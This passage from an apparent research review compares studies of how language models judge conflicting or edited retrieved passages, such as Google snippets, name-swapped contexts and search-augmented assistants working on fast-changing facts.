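The researchers next had Claude Instant edit the "Yes" passages, and compared the edits with a baseline that only added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding scientific references or information, or making the tone more objective, either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Opening the passage with a line identifying the question it was about raised the win rate substantially, even though the line contained no evidence.

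Another successful edit added one sentence that made the passage's answer obvious. Wan and colleagues count this as a change in relevance, but the added sentence comes close to simply asserting the answer, so directness could explain the gain. Directness cannot explain the effect of the opening line, which supports neither answer.

People often treat references and a neutral tone as signs of credibility. The models were not necessarily wrong to ignore them here, because a language model had added them, so they were no evidence of the original page's reliability. The larger problem is that a website owner could make a page more persuasive to these models without improving its evidence.

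Similarity mattered in Wan and colleagues' experiment, where models had to choose between two passages, but hardly at all in DRUID, where they judged one at a time. DRUID also contains mostly top-ranked passages, 98% of which annotators considered relevant, so the passages may have varied too little for an effect to show. The exception for GPT-4 suggests that stronger models may depend less on similarity, though one model is weak evidence.

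The researchers instructed models to use only the text, and they kept only passages that, when given alone, led the model to the passage's answer, so the experiment does not test stored answers. They also did not measure fact popularity or evidence coherence.

Some of the disagreements are also only apparent. Two pages give different answers about whether coral snakes live in Africa because one covers Old World species and the other covers American ones. Pages on whether the Florida panther is close to extinction differ partly because the population has recovered. A model that must choose "Yes" or "No" cannot point out these reasons.

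### Searches that return several answers

Search results can conflict even when a question has one right answer. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) took questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous and collected up to ten Google snippets for each. Annotators found more than one possible answer in the snippets for about 25% of the questions.

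The 25% estimates how often snippets suggest different answers, and fewer of the pages themselves may contradict each other. The instructions encouraged annotators to accept an answer as possible if the snippet seemed relevant. One example in the instructions asks when Croatia finished third in the World Cup, and the snippets yield "1998", "2022" and "1998 and 2022". The "1998" comes from a July 2018 article that was correct when it appeared.

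All three models gave fewer exactly correct answers when the snippets conflicted:

| Model | Snippets conflict | Snippets agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.8% | 53.1% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 42.5% | 52.0% |

The annotators' most common reason for choosing an answer was that most snippets supported it. Telling the models to choose answers this way raised Claude's and Phi-3's scores on the conflicting questions by about two points, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's by about two. Keeping only snippets from Wikipedia, government and university sites did not improve GPT-4o-mini's score either. Because the scores measure only whether a model was right, and not which snippets it followed, they cannot show whether models follow the majority without being told to.

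Liu and colleagues mention popularity only as a possible explanation for one result. With conflicting snippets, GPT-4o-mini did better on questions about who did something than on questions about when, where or how. They suggest that famous names occur often in training text, which helps the model recognise the right one. They did not count how often the names occur, record the model's answers without the snippets, or measure coherence. The difference may also arise because dates and open-ended explanations are harder to match to the reference answer.

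### What control adds, and what it leaves out

In a controlled test in the same paper, Liu and colleagues took another set of questions and swapped names in some of the snippets. Phi-3's rate of exact answers fell from 30.3% with no swaps to 28.6% with swaps in a quarter of the snippets and 25.9% with swaps in half. The questions were the same each time, so the swaps caused the fall.

Phi-3's gap with natural conflicts was larger, at 9.5 points, but it comes from comparing different questions. "How" questions had conflicting snippets almost 40% of the time and "who" questions about 20%, and "how" questions may be harder regardless of the snippets. Because the researchers did not control the passages, they cannot tell how much of the gap comes from conflict.

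The swaps produce only one kind of conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a scheme from Cattan and colleagues (2025) that separates differing opinions, outdated information and factual errors in search results. A model should report both sides of a dispute, prefer the newer page when the facts have changed, and reject an error. An experiment in which every contrary passage is false can only test whether a model rejects errors.

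Researchers could keep some of both advantages by editing one detail in a real page, as Wu and colleagues did with drug dosages and sports records. They could also use old versions of web pages, which contradict some of a model's correct answers from memory, though nobody wrote them to mislead. They could then use page views to compare famous subjects with obscure ones.

### Models that run their own searches

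The models in these four studies date from 2024 or earlier, and they read passages that researchers had selected. Current assistants can write their own queries and choose which pages to open. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested such systems on facts that change quickly. Web search made every model more accurate, but even leading models with search struggled, mainly with reasoning after they had retrieved the information.

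A failure at that stage may have occurred because the model kept an outdated answer from memory, relied on an old page, or combined correct pages badly. Only the first is resistance to contrary text. GPT-5.4 also performed substantially worse with third-party search than with its built-in search, so a result for one pairing of model and search tool may not hold when the same model uses another tool.

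*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) warns that noisy or irrelevant search results can make a model less able to decline to answer when it should. In one example, a model correctly declines without search but searches unnecessarily when it has the tool.

The search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes obscure entities because models often have not stored enough about them, so it is a good test of whether a model can find missing information. To test whether fame makes a model less likely to accept contrary evidence it finds, researchers would also need questions about famous entities and a record of the model's answer before the search, the pages it opened and its final answer.
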